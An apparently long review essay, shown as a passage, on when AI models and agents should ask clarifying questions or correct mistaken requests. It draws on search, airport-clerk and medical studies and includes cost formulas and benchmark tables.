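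The search results may be a better guide to that. *User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search* (Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani, 2021) describes a model trained to predict how many clicks a question would get. It performed up to 40% better when it was given the search results as well as the query and the question. The results contain clues to how many things the query could mean and whether the page already covers them. Sekulić and colleagues assumed that questions with more clicks are better, but the MIMICS-Duo ratings give reason to doubt this. Their model is still useful for forecasting demand.

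### Many questions, and questions aloud

One question is rarely enough to identify a product among thousands. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) describes an online experiment in which people looked for a product by answering questions about it. They answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, though some got tired or gave up over irrelevant questions. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful.

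However, between 12% and 17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. If 12% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, only about a quarter of people who answer 11 questions will get them all right. A system that removes any product that doesn't match an answer will therefore often remove the right one. It should instead treat each answer as evidence that later answers can outweigh.

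Spoken search is closer to a conversation with an assistant than typed search is, because a voice device can read out only one or two results and the listener can't skim a list. Kiesel and colleagues studied clarifying questions about spoken queries in *Toward Voice Query Clarification* (2018) and found, according to Aliannejadi and colleagues, that people like to be asked them. This is encouraging because a spoken question is harder to ignore than one on a page. But people can enjoy being asked without getting better results, so the finding is only weak evidence that the questions make search more accurate.

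### From a results page to a conversation

Bing's users could easily ignore a question because the results were already on the page below it. The participants in the Bellevue study could do the same. When an assistant asks a question and waits for a reply, people have nothing to read, so they have to answer even if the assistant would have understood their request without asking.

Clarifying questions take up much more of people's time when they can't be skipped. Suppose a question takes ten seconds to read and answer, and ten people in a hundred need it. If the other ninety skip it on a results page, the hundred people spend 100 seconds in total, or ten seconds for each person helped. If an assistant makes everyone answer before it continues, they spend 1,000 seconds, or 100 for each person helped. The low click rates on Bing are therefore a reason for designers of assistants to be cautious,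 since a question that most people would have skipped delays everyone when an answer is required.

An assistant can avoid much of this delay by copying the layout of the results page. It can answer the most likely reading of the request and put its question at the end, where people who already have what they need can ignore it. This works when the answer is short and a wrong guess does no harm. It works less well when the answer would take an hour to produce. When the assistant is about to act, asking first may be worth the wait.

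In other ways, assistants are better placed to ask than Bing was. Bing offered at most five answers, and its annotators could usually think of a meaning that the options missed. People can answer an assistant in their own words, and a language model can use a reply like "neither, I meant the one in Nebraska". The assistant can also write a question for a particular request instead of filling in a template. Researchers are still working out how to judge such questions. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to write clarifying questions and simulate users' replies, describes the evaluation of clarifying questions at scale as understudied.

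Reply rates alone can't show whether clarifying questions help when an assistant waits for a reply before answering. On Bing, people could show that a question was useless by not clicking it. In a conversation with such an assistant, a person who wants the answer has to reply even to a pointless question, so the assistant could get replies to nearly all its questions and still be asking far too many.

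## When should an assistant ask before it answers or acts?

Waiting for a reply to a question delays everyone, so an assistant needs a way to decide which requests justify asking one. The basic method, which is older than language models, is to weigh the disruption of asking against the likely harm from a wrong guess.

### A rule from an email program

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they would want to use their calendar. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked them, or filled in an appointment without asking. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the program can start an action.

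Horvitz chose between the options by expected utility, which averages the value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the person wants the appointment,

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

The program uses similar formulas to evaluate doing nothing and asking, and it takes the option with the highest result. Asking is usually a compromise, since a question annoys people less than an unwanted action but is slower than doing what they wanted.

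Suppose an unwanted appointment window wastes 10 seconds of a person's time, a missing one wastes 8, and a question takes 2. If p is the probability that the person wants the window, opening it wastes 10(1 − p) seconds on average, and doing nothing wastes 8p. To waste the least time, the program should do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and open the window when it is above 80%.

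Someone who makes a request of an assistant wants something done, so doing nothing is rarely sensible, and only the choice between asking and acting remains. Let p now be the probability that the assistant's best reading is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. Acting costs nothing extra if the reading is right and L if it is wrong, which averages (1 − p)L. Asking costs c either way. The assistant should therefore ask when

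(1 − p)L > c

The table applies the formula to a request where p is 0.8 and a question takes one minute. The last column uses the rearranged form, p > 1 − c/L.

| Cost of a wrong reading | Average cost of acting | Better choice | Probability above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.4 minutes | Act | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | Either | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask | 90% |
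| 60 minutes | 12 minutes | Ask | 98.3% |

How much harm a question or an unwanted action does depends on the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted window does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, and LookOut let people set the thresholds themselves. A question might take a minute if the person is at their keyboard, but an agent that stops to ask at midnight may sit idle until morning.

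LookOut could also do part of the job. If it couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the person. An assistant can similarly draft an email without sending it, which makes a misreading much easier to fix. Horvitz didn't report testing whether LookOut's choices left people better off, so his paper supports the reasoning more than any particular threshold.

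### Unhelpful replies and bad estimates

The rule applies when the user's reply always makes the request clear. If the reply does so only a fraction r of the time, and the assistant otherwise uses its best guess, asking prevents only that fraction of the expected loss. The assistant should then ask when r(1 − p)L > c. In the ten-minute example, the reply has to make the request clear more than half the time for the question to be worth asking.

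Replies can also be wrong, as at least 12% were in the product-search experiment. If that share of replies leads the assistant to misread the request, asking takes 1 + 0.12 × 10 = 2.2 minutes on average, slightly more than the 2 minutes for acting on the best guess.

Overestimating p usually does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a wrong reading wastes 10 minutes and a question takes 1. If the assistant believes p is 0.95 when it is really 0.8, it acts and loses 2 minutes on average, when asking would have taken 1. If it believes p is 0.8 when it is really 0.95, it asks and spends 1 minute, when acting would have lost 0.5 on average. An unnecessary question wastes at most c, but failing to ask a necessary one can waste nearly L. An assistant with a poor estimate of p should therefore lean towards asking when a mistake would be serious.

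Overconfidence is a danger because a model can give the same answer every time and still miss another valid reading, as when a question could refer to either of the two *Jungle Book* films.

### Estimating the value of a question

The value of information is how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision. A clarifying question has no such value if no possible reply would change what the assistant does. Suppose a user asks where the Colosseum is. Asking whether they mean the city or the country would reduce uncertainty, but the assistant can answer "Rome, Italy" either way.

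Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, used a language model to estimate this value. For ambiguous factual questions, their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. The model lists five things the person might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each of the five meanings. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
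3. The model writes five possible questions. For each question, it generates the reply that a person with each meaning would give, revises the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. The program subtracts the cost of reading and writing the messages, then asks the best question if that has a higher value than answering.

REVOIR doesn't need a single figure for L, because an answer can be partly right under several readings. But the scores all come from the same language model. If the right reading isn't among the model's five guesses, the calculation can strongly favour a bad answer.

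Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on questions from AmbigQA. A second model played the user, working from a written description of what the user had meant, and a judge model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.451 |
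| Ask until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Reason step by step, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| The same, with a vote among 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, shortest messages | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, longest messages | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| See the correct answer and reword it | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR scored well with relatively few questions, but no method gained more than a modest benefit from asking. With nearly two questions per conversation, REVOIR closed about a third of the gap between its score when answering directly and its score when shown the correct answer. The voting method scored higher, but used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the longest REVOIR setting. The fine-tuned model averaged 3.3 questions and did worse than the model that asked none.

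In another version of the test, the simulated person could reject an answer and explain what was wrong. At the shortest message setting, REVOIR asked only 1.0 question per conversation and received 1.25 corrections. Step-by-step reasoning asked 4.5 questions, more than before, for almost the same final score. When people can easily correct mistakes, L is small, so it often makes sense to answer first, and REVOIR was the only method that took advantage of this.

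One result suggests the assistant may be able to cover several interpretations in one answer instead of asking or guessing. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, direct answers written with some reasoning beat every method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model listed the actors from several versions. The judge did not penalise length, which favours this approach, but when the answer is this short, most people would probably prefer a list to a question.

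The benefit was larger on cooking tasks where each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a method that asked at every opportunity, partly because it was shown other users' preferences as examples. Without those examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as always asking, but with one eleventh of the questions.

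### Models that recognise ambiguity but don't ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models ask for clarification when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. All ten models were old by then, and the newest were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version.

Most of the models Su and Cardie tested recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But the models nearly always answered when they were simply asked the questions. Even the Claude models, which requested clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

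When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but were even less likely to ask for clarification. The passages also did little to help them recognise ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie think the models treated the passages as a sign that a question was answerable. An assistant that searches the web before replying could make the same mistake, even when its results contain evidence that the question has a second meaning.

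The word "knowing" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. Without passages to read, several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled 65% of all questions "ambiguous" at random would recognise 65% of the ambiguous ones, so the high recognition rates partly reflect a tendency to label any question ambiguous.

Failing to ask was not always a mistake. AmbigQA includes readings that few people intend, and a wrong guess about a film's release date does little harm. Su and Cardie's behaviour categories also don't distinguish an answer that covers two readings from one that ignores the second.

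Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training rewards. If human raters prefer a response that looks immediately useful, training favors direct answers over questions. This is plausible, because a rater who judges one response at a time sees the delay from a question but not the better answer that might follow. But Su and Cardie did not train any models to test this explanation. Another possibility is that the models had seen far more examples of questions followed by answers than by further questions.

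Newer models have also asked too few questions in several tests. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gave models ambiguous programming tasks and counted how many questions they asked before writing code. Nearly all, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer than the tasks required. Extra thinking could make the code more accurate but didn't lead models to ask more questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer with thinking switched on.

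Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.4-mini, which rarely asked anything when its reasoning effort was set above low. They suggest that models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to decide whether they need more information.

### Choosing the question

Deciding to ask is only half the problem, because the assistant also has to find out the right thing. CLAIM, the system from Yang and colleagues that detects unclear requests by comparing the answers of five models, chooses its questions in a similar way. It writes three candidate questions, has a model simulate the person's reply to each, and then gives the request and the reply to the same five models. The best question is the one that most reduces the disagreement between their answers:

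information gain = entropy before the question − entropy after the reply

Suppose that for the request "Recommend some coffee shops", two of the five models give similar answers and the other three all differ. The entropy is 1.33. If the system asks where the person is and four of the models then agree, the entropy falls to 0.50, a gain of 0.83. If it asks about price and only three agree, with the other two still different from each other, the entropy falls to 0.95, a gain of 0.38. The system therefore asks about location, which has the larger gain.

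Yang and colleagues used this slow process to create about 10,000 training examples, then trained a small model to decide and ask in one step. On one test set, choosing the examples by information gain raised the share of requests for which the model asked about the right missing detail from 43% to 55%, and a final stage of training raised it to 57%. Information gain brought similar or larger improvements on the other two sets, but the final stage reduced accuracy on one of them.

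Even so, the finished model often asked about the wrong detail. Information gain also rewards agreement between answers whether or not the agreed answer is better for the person, a weakness that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise. And CLAIM simulates only one reply to each question, so a lucky reply can make a question look useful.

A model's choice of clarifying question is hard to grade when several questions would be reasonable. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this by using logic, planning and arithmetic problems that each lack at most one necessary fact. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, we can't work out how many are left without knowing how many she started with. The model has to choose the right question from a list. For some planning problems, the right choice is "No questions needed", because the shortest plan is the same whatever the missing fact turns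 out to be.

The best models scored over 90% on the arithmetic, but none exceeded 50% on the logic or planning problems. Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. A simple search program that worked backwards from the goal solved nearly all the problems, which suggests that models with better reasoning could score much higher.

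Limiting the test to problems that a model could solve once it had every fact barely changed the logic scores, and the best planning score rose only to 54%. This more lasting result shows that solving a problem and noticing what information is missing are partly separate abilities, so a model that does well on complete problems may not ask the right question about an incomplete one.

### When to ask during a long task

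The value of a question can fall as an agent works. If an agent spends 30 steps building a report on calendar quarters before it learns that the person meant fiscal quarters, the answer comes too late to save those steps. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work already committed)

They then measured the effect in 84 tasks with missing information. They supplied the missing facts at fixed points in the work instead of letting the agents ask. The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. "Goal" means that the request didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means that it didn't specify which data to use.

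| When the information arrived | Tools, goal | Tools, input | Code, goal | Code, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

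On the tool tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark was the first or second action. An agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce should ask almost immediately.

On the code tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work still succeeded far more often than agents that never learned it, so the abstract goes too far when it says that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each column is based on 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and some differences are plainly noise. For example, agents did better on code tasks when they received the input information slightly late than when they had it from the start.

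*SWE-Clar* (2026) supports asking early in software projects. It compares agents that ask all their questions before writing code with agents that can keep asking as they work. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked everything first, and 7 only when it could keep asking. With the other model, the numbers were 29 and 3. The agents that could keep asking seem to have had trouble fitting late answers into code they had already written, although in principle they have an advantage, because some gaps become visible only once the work begins.

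Gulati and colleagues also gave agents a tool for asking questions and ran 100 sessions per model, all with something missing from the request. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The first questions therefore came too late to be much use if the goal was unclear.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in about half of a set of incomplete tasks. Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier", but that rate isn't obviously excessive. They also note that it succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.2's questions did harm.

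### How often is too often?

A test in which nearly every request is unclear can't show whether an assistant asks too often. On IN3, the set of mostly vague instructions, a model that always asked would be right 88% of the time. CLAIM's trained model was right 87% of the time, and *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents according to the value of a clarification, reports 84%. Both scores are lower than a model would get by always asking, assuming CLEAT's test had the same mix of requests. CLEAT does show that methods that ask about equally often can differ a lot in how well they choose when to ask.

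In coding tests, some assistants ask too few questions and others ask too many. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. ClarifyGPT writes several programs for the same request and asks about differences in how they behave. It asks many unnecessary questions, presumably because two programs can differ in ways the person doesn't care about. CONTRA's method tries to filter out the unnecessary questions. With four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it balanced asking too little against asking too much better than either approach.

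Agents in everyday use may ask more readily than benchmarks suggest. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. MarketNews reports that the comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions and that the agent's questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did.

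This pattern fits the rule, since complex work usually has more possible readings and a mistake wastes more of the work. But we can't tell from the figures which questions people needed. An agent that asked about trivial details in 16.4% of turns would have the same figure as one that asked just as often but only when it mattered.

How much a question delays the work also depends on whether the user is watching. CFA UK reports in a summary of the same study that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gain experience. Those users may be doing something else when a question arrives. An agent working without step-by-step approval should ask its questions together at the start where possible, or carry on with parts of the task that don't depend on the reply.

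### Simulated users and real people

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, which make experiments easy to run and repeat. Researchers also know the exact goal each one was given, whereas a log of real conversations doesn't show exactly what the user wanted. But a simulated user replies immediately and doesn't get bored, and its instructions usually contain the missing information. In terms of the rule, r is close to 1 and the waiting time is zero, so these tests probably make asking look better than it is.

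REVOIR still did well when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user less cooperative by having it answer some questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." They also asked nine people to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people and the simulated user agreed on 72 of 89 conversations.

People were satisfied with 74 of the answers, so a simulated user that accepted every answer would have agreed with them slightly more often than this one did. After allowing for chance, the agreement is only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.37. The simulated user rejected 18 answers, 10 of which people would have accepted. A test that relies on it may therefore exaggerate how often answers need correcting and how much asking first helps.

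Yang and colleagues had experts and general users compare CLAIM's responses with those of other models. They preferred CLAIM to most of these models more often than not, but saw less difference between it and the larger ones. However, they were judging sample requests and hadn't been interrupted during their own work. On Bing, ratings of this kind had almost no relationship to which questions people clicked.

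A better test would have people do their own tasks, randomly assign them an assistant that asks more or less often, and measure the total time until they have a result they can use. It would also include people who can't supply the missing fact because they don't know it matters. For example, a simulated user playing a daughter, with "my father started new tablets in March" in its instructions, would mention the tablets as soon as an assistant asked about recent changes. A real daughter might not realize the tablets matter and might talk about his lost keys instead.

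## What if a request is clear but mistaken?

A traveller at an airport asks, "Where is the tax refund station?" The question is clear and complete, and it has a correct answer. But that answer won't help someone who hasn't checked in yet. To reclaim tax on their purchases, they must check in, take their suitcase back so that customs can inspect it, and then go to the refund station. The example comes from Kilian's *Right Answers to Wrong Questions* (2025), a short account of how people can get what they asked for and still fail at what they were trying to do.

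Measures of ambiguity don't detect this kind of problem. Everybody who searched for the refund station would click the same map, so click entropy would be close to zero. A language model asked ten times would give the same directions each time. The rule for deciding when to ask a question doesn't help either, because it depends on the chance that the assistant has misread the request. Here the assistant has read the request correctly, but the traveller is mistaken about how refunds work.

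### What airport clerks do about mistaken requests

The full study has the same title, *Right answers to wrong questions* (Kilian, Elsweiler and Ruthven, 2025), and draws on the Munich Airport interviews that also produced the 20 categories of travellers' questions. The eight clerks, all women aged from about 25 to 61, talked for 621 minutes in total. The researchers meant to study airport visitors' behaviour in general, but noticed during the interviews that clerks kept describing requests that seemed reasonable but were wrong for the task.

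In some of these requests, people asked for the wrong thing. In others, they asked too early, too late or at the wrong office. Suppose a passenger at Munich airport has bought a ticket from Iberia for a flight that another airline, Vueling, operates. The passenger asks "Where is Iberia?", and the clerk sends them to Iberia's desk, seven or eight minutes' walk from the right one. If the passenger happens to mention Barcelona, the clerk realises something is wrong, because Iberia flies from Munich only to Madrid.

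The clerks detect a mistaken request by looking at the person's situation or asking about it, and watching for anything that doesn't fit. For example, somebody who asks for gate D22 while holding a suitcase probably hasn't checked in. The clerks then repair the request by explaining what the task requires, sometimes going through the whole procedure in order. If the task is impossible for now, they listen, explain why, and say when to try again.

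A search engine's "Did you mean" link works differently, as do most clarifying questions. Kilian and colleagues point out that systems use them only when unsure what the person wants, and that they help people state their request more precisely without challenging it. If an assistant asked "Which airline's desk do you need?", the passenger would confidently reply "Iberia". Asking "Where are you flying to?" would expose the mistake, because that question is about the journey rather than the request.

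People often resist such questions. One clerk said of some passengers that "they want help, but they don't want to say where they're flying to." These passengers believe they have asked something simple and expect a quick answer. Some also reject the correction and repeat their original request, so the clerks confirm the correction several times or hand over an official leaflet.

People resisted less when the mistake itself kept the clerk from answering. One man asked for directions to his hotel, but the clerk couldn't find it in Munich. When she asked whether it was really there, he realised he was thinking of his hotel in Berlin. An assistant may therefore do better to state the obstacle ("Iberia doesn't fly from Munich to Barcelona") than to ask a question whose purpose the person can't see.

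The study can't show how common mistaken requests are. The clerks could describe only the mistakes they had noticed, sometimes because an angry traveller came back. The researchers also didn't interview the travellers, who may have had their own reasons for not saying where they were going.

### The XY problem

Programmers call one common kind of mistaken request an XY problem. A person wants X, assumes Y will achieve it, gets stuck on Y, and asks only about Y. The Wooledge wiki, a site about writing commands for Unix computers, gives the example of a beginner who asks how to print the last three characters of a filename but wants the file's extension, the part after the final dot. Taking the last three characters works for "report.pdf", but gives "peg" for "photo.jpeg".

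This resembles the compromise that Taylor saw at library desks, except that the person has shaped the request to fit their own half-finished plan instead of the library's files. Similarly, the daughter who asks for the symptoms of dementia wants to know why her father is confused, but she has already built an answer into her request.

The real goal behind a request can be hard to find because there may be several goals, each further back than the last. Microsoft's *How do I determine whether Explorer is showing or hiding file extensions?* (2024) describes a programmer who wants to know whether the Windows file browser is set to show extensions. The post gives the command for checking, then suggests that the programmer may really want to display a filename the way Windows does. The setting isn't enough for that, because Windows always hides some extensions and always shows others. A second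 command takes a filename and returns the name Windows would display. But even that can be wrong, because the displayed name may depend on the file itself. On a Swedish computer, for example, the shortcut to Task Manager appears under a Swedish name. A helper who stopped at the first plausible goal would therefore have replaced one inadequate answer with another.

### Do models address the goal?

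Ai2's *XYBench*, published in November 2026, tests how language models respond to XY problems. In one example, someone asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the actual problem is that the cupcakes are too warm to frost.

Of the test's 8,115 questions, 1,557 come from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, 184 from the related Stack Exchange sites, and 102 from a set the researchers compiled by hand. A language model wrote the other 6,272, using guides from the how-to site WikiHow and mistakes a reader might plausibly make. More than three quarters of the questions are therefore synthetic, although Ai2 describes them as "real-world".

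XYBench measures three things about a response:

- whether it contains a solution to the stated request and, separately, a solution to the underlying goal
- whether it concentrates on the request, on the goal, or on both about equally
- whether it steers the person towards the goal while discouraging or avoiding the mistaken approach

Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the judge. Two people also assessed 500 responses and agreed with its judgments at least 97.5% of the time on whether a solution was present, 85% to 93% on the steering, and 74% to 80% on the emphasis.

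The five models that Ai2 tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which have stronger successors. On the Stack Overflow questions, the models mentioned a fix for the underlying goal in 59% to 71% of responses, similar to the top human answers at 67%. But they focused on that goal in only 35% to 41%, compared with 55% for the human answers. In many cases, a model mentioned the right fix but gave most of its response to the wrong one. This matters to readers who want a quick solution and try the first suggestion.

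The gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks. It appears on emphasis, the measure on which the judge was least reliable. The researchers also worked out each forum question's underlying goal from its accepted and highest-scoring answers, so the best human answers met a standard that was partly based on them.

A more basic limit is that XYBench can't show how often people would find redirection unwelcome, because it excludes questions for which a literal answer would have been enough. An assistant that second-guessed every user would do very well on the questions that remain.

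### False assumptions in medical questions

A mistaken request can do more harm when it concerns health. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 585 questions that rest on false beliefs about cancer. In one, a man with colorectal cancer believes he will have to wear a colostomy bag forever, and a relative asks how he can manage social situations with it. Surgeons can often reconnect the bowel, so he may not need a permanent bag. Kind, practical advice about living with one would reinforce his mistake.

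GPT-5 fully corrected 42.1% of the false assumptions, the most of any model, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet with 40.0%.

Those models are now old, and the questions were unusually hard. Zhu and colleagues had three even older models write questions based on common myths, and kept the ones that a model then failed to correct. Physicians checked the questions afterwards, but a few remain debatable. For example, one person asks how often a brother with melanoma should have his skin examined. The expected response points out that melanoma can also develop in the eyes or inside the body, which is useful to know but doesn't contradict anything in the question.

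Models do much better on questions that weren't selected for difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used conversations from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer patients. GPT-5 corrected about 85% of the false assumptions in patients' first questions, twice its rate on Cancer-Myth. Within two follow-up questions, its correction rate on these conversations fell to about 50%. Much of the decline came from the model building on its own earlier errors, which made false assumptions harder to correct once the first answer had missed them. The model did better when the researchers replaced its previous answers with a doctor's.

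Noticing the mistake isn't always enough. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) searched 33,090 AskDocs exchanges for cases where the doctor answered a different question from the one the patient asked, and found 1,103, or about one in thirty. When they gave these questions to language models, the models often pointed out the patient's false assumption and then answered the original question anyway.

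In their example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to remove a splinter from it. Diabetes makes foot infections dangerous, so she needs someone to examine the toe at once. GPT-5 told her not to remove the splinter if the toe was red, although she had already said it was, and then explained how to do it.

### The case for answering what people ask

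Many people who ask for help online are tired of others assuming they have an XY problem. A reader of the Microsoft post jokingly described the opposite, an "XX problem", in which somebody asks about X because they want to do X. Another replied that he has to fill his forum questions with reasons why he really needs what he is asking about.

Giving those reasons can take much longer than answering the question. A programmer who posts as relix on the forum Hacker News complained of having to justify questions that others could answer in about three minutes, when explaining all the constraints would take two days. An expert has often already ruled out the obvious alternatives, and a helper who insists on hearing why is asking the expert to repeat that work in public.

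Second-guessing a request can also be condescending, and the person doing it can be wrong. In a chat log on the Wooledge wiki, somebody wants to remove version numbers from a list of software packages. One helper suggests a command. A more experienced helper calls it "stupid" because it fails on a package name he made up, and tells the questioner, "you don't have a clue what you're doing". The questioner's list turns out to contain names on which the first command works and the experienced helper's own command fails.

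The same page has a case where asking why helped. Somebody asks how to get the size of a file. Further questions reveal that they have a corrupted 500-megabyte file and a slow connection, and plan to write a program that checks the file piece by piece. A tool called rsync already does the whole job. These logs are anecdotes chosen by people who like asking why, but even so, some of the logs include wrong guesses.

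Experiments show that models, too, correct people who are right. Zhu and colleagues tried to make Gemini 2.5 Pro better at catching false assumptions by optimising its instructions. Its score on questions with false assumptions rose from 41% to 88%, but its score on 150 questions without one fell from 96% to 68%. When they instead added a second model to a GPT-4o system to watch for false assumptions, the system wrongly objected to 65% of the sound questions. (The paper's abstract gives 80% as the benefit and 41% as the drawback, but no single model in the detailed results has both figures.) The 150 questions were especially likely to cause false alarms, because a model had written each one to contain a false assumption and physicians had then found none.

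How much this matters depends on how many requests are mistaken. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and judged that about 13% contained a false assumption. They then scored several methods for catching false assumptions and weighted the results to match:

overall score = 0.13 × score on mistaken questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions

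Simply answering the question worked best. The methods that flagged the most false assumptions also flagged the most true ones, mainly because the models tended to reject any claim they couldn't verify.

Gemini 3 Flash with web search was among the more accurate checkers. On a set of artificial factual questions, it rejected 94% of the false assumptions but also 24% of the true ones. If the same rates held for 1,000 ordinary requests, 130 of them mistaken, it would catch about 122 mistakes and wrongly correct roughly 206 people, so nearly two thirds of its corrections would be wrong.

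The weighted score doesn't settle the argument in favour of literal answers, because it counts every error equally. An unnecessary remark about a colostomy bag takes a few seconds to read, while leaving out a needed one may leave a patient dreading something that won't happen. The 13% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 questions. The true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and Wang and colleagues expect it to be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where most people know little. Stronger models should make fewer false corrections, but even with the facts right they can misjudge why somebody is asking.

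### Three ways to answer the filename question

Suppose two people ask an assistant how to get the last three characters of a filename. One wants the extension. The other wants the number from files named "scan-017" and "scan-018", which have no extension. The assistant can answer the question as asked, answer the question it thinks they should have asked, or briefly answer the first and then raise the second.

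| Response | The person who wants the extension | The person who wants the number |
|---|---|---|
| Only Y | Has a program that works until it meets "photo.jpeg" | Has what they need |
| Only X | Has what they need | Has to ask again, and probably to explain why |
| Y, then X | Has what they need, if they read to the end | Has what they need and one sentence to ignore |

The combined response might read: "`${name: -3}` gives the last three characters. If you want the extension, `${name##*.}` also handles longer ones, such as .jpeg."

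Suppose that tracing the fault in the program takes ten minutes, asking again takes one minute, and reading the extra sentence takes five seconds. If 100 people ask and half of them want the extension, answering only Y wastes 500 minutes, answering only X wastes 50, and giving both wastes about 8. With these times, giving both wastes the least time whenever between 1% and 91% of the people asking are mistaken, so the assistant doesn't need a good estimate of that share.

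This assumes that everyone reads the second sentence. If a fifth of the people who need it skip it, the combined response wastes 108 minutes in the same example, and answering only X is better. The combined response is then best only when between about 1% and 30% of people are mistaken. When a mistake is likely, the assistant should therefore put X first and Y after it. It should also say why X might matter, as the remark about .jpeg does, so that people can quickly tell whether it applies to them.

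Human helpers have a reason to ask about the goal before answering, because a volunteer who explains Y and then has to explain X has done the work twice. An assistant can write both answers in seconds, so it has less reason to withhold the answer to Y until the person explains their goal. If the person has already said that they need exactly three characters, the assistant should believe them and leave X out.

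The answer to the tax refund question needs a different order, because a traveller who hears the directions first may walk off before the rest. One of the Munich clerks described people who shout their questions from a distance as they pass. The assistant should start with "You'll need to check in first", then explain about customs, and give the location last.

Giving the woman with the splinter instructions for removing it is unsafe, even with a warning, because she hopes to deal with the toe herself and the steps would encourage her to try. The assistant should leave them out, tell her to have the toe examined immediately, and explain that diabetes makes an infection there dangerous.

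## Where does the comparison fail when the system carries out instructions?

Suppose a charity manager tells an agent to "clean up the old files in this folder", which holds 400 documents and is shared with several colleagues. A search engine given the same words would return articles about tidying folders and leave her documents unchanged, but the agent changes the folder itself. "Clean up" could mean deleting, archiving or sorting files, and "old" could mean files that nobody has opened for years or drafts that a later version has replaced.

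Search research describes this kind of uncertainty well but is less helpful for deciding how to handle it, because several of its findings depend on the system only showing people results.

### One outcome instead of a list

Diversification works because a results page can serve the second most likely reading as well as the first. An agent handling a file has to act on one reading, because the file is either in the folder or not. If the agent deletes drafts that the manager wanted archived, it doesn't help her that the agent considered archiving almost as likely.

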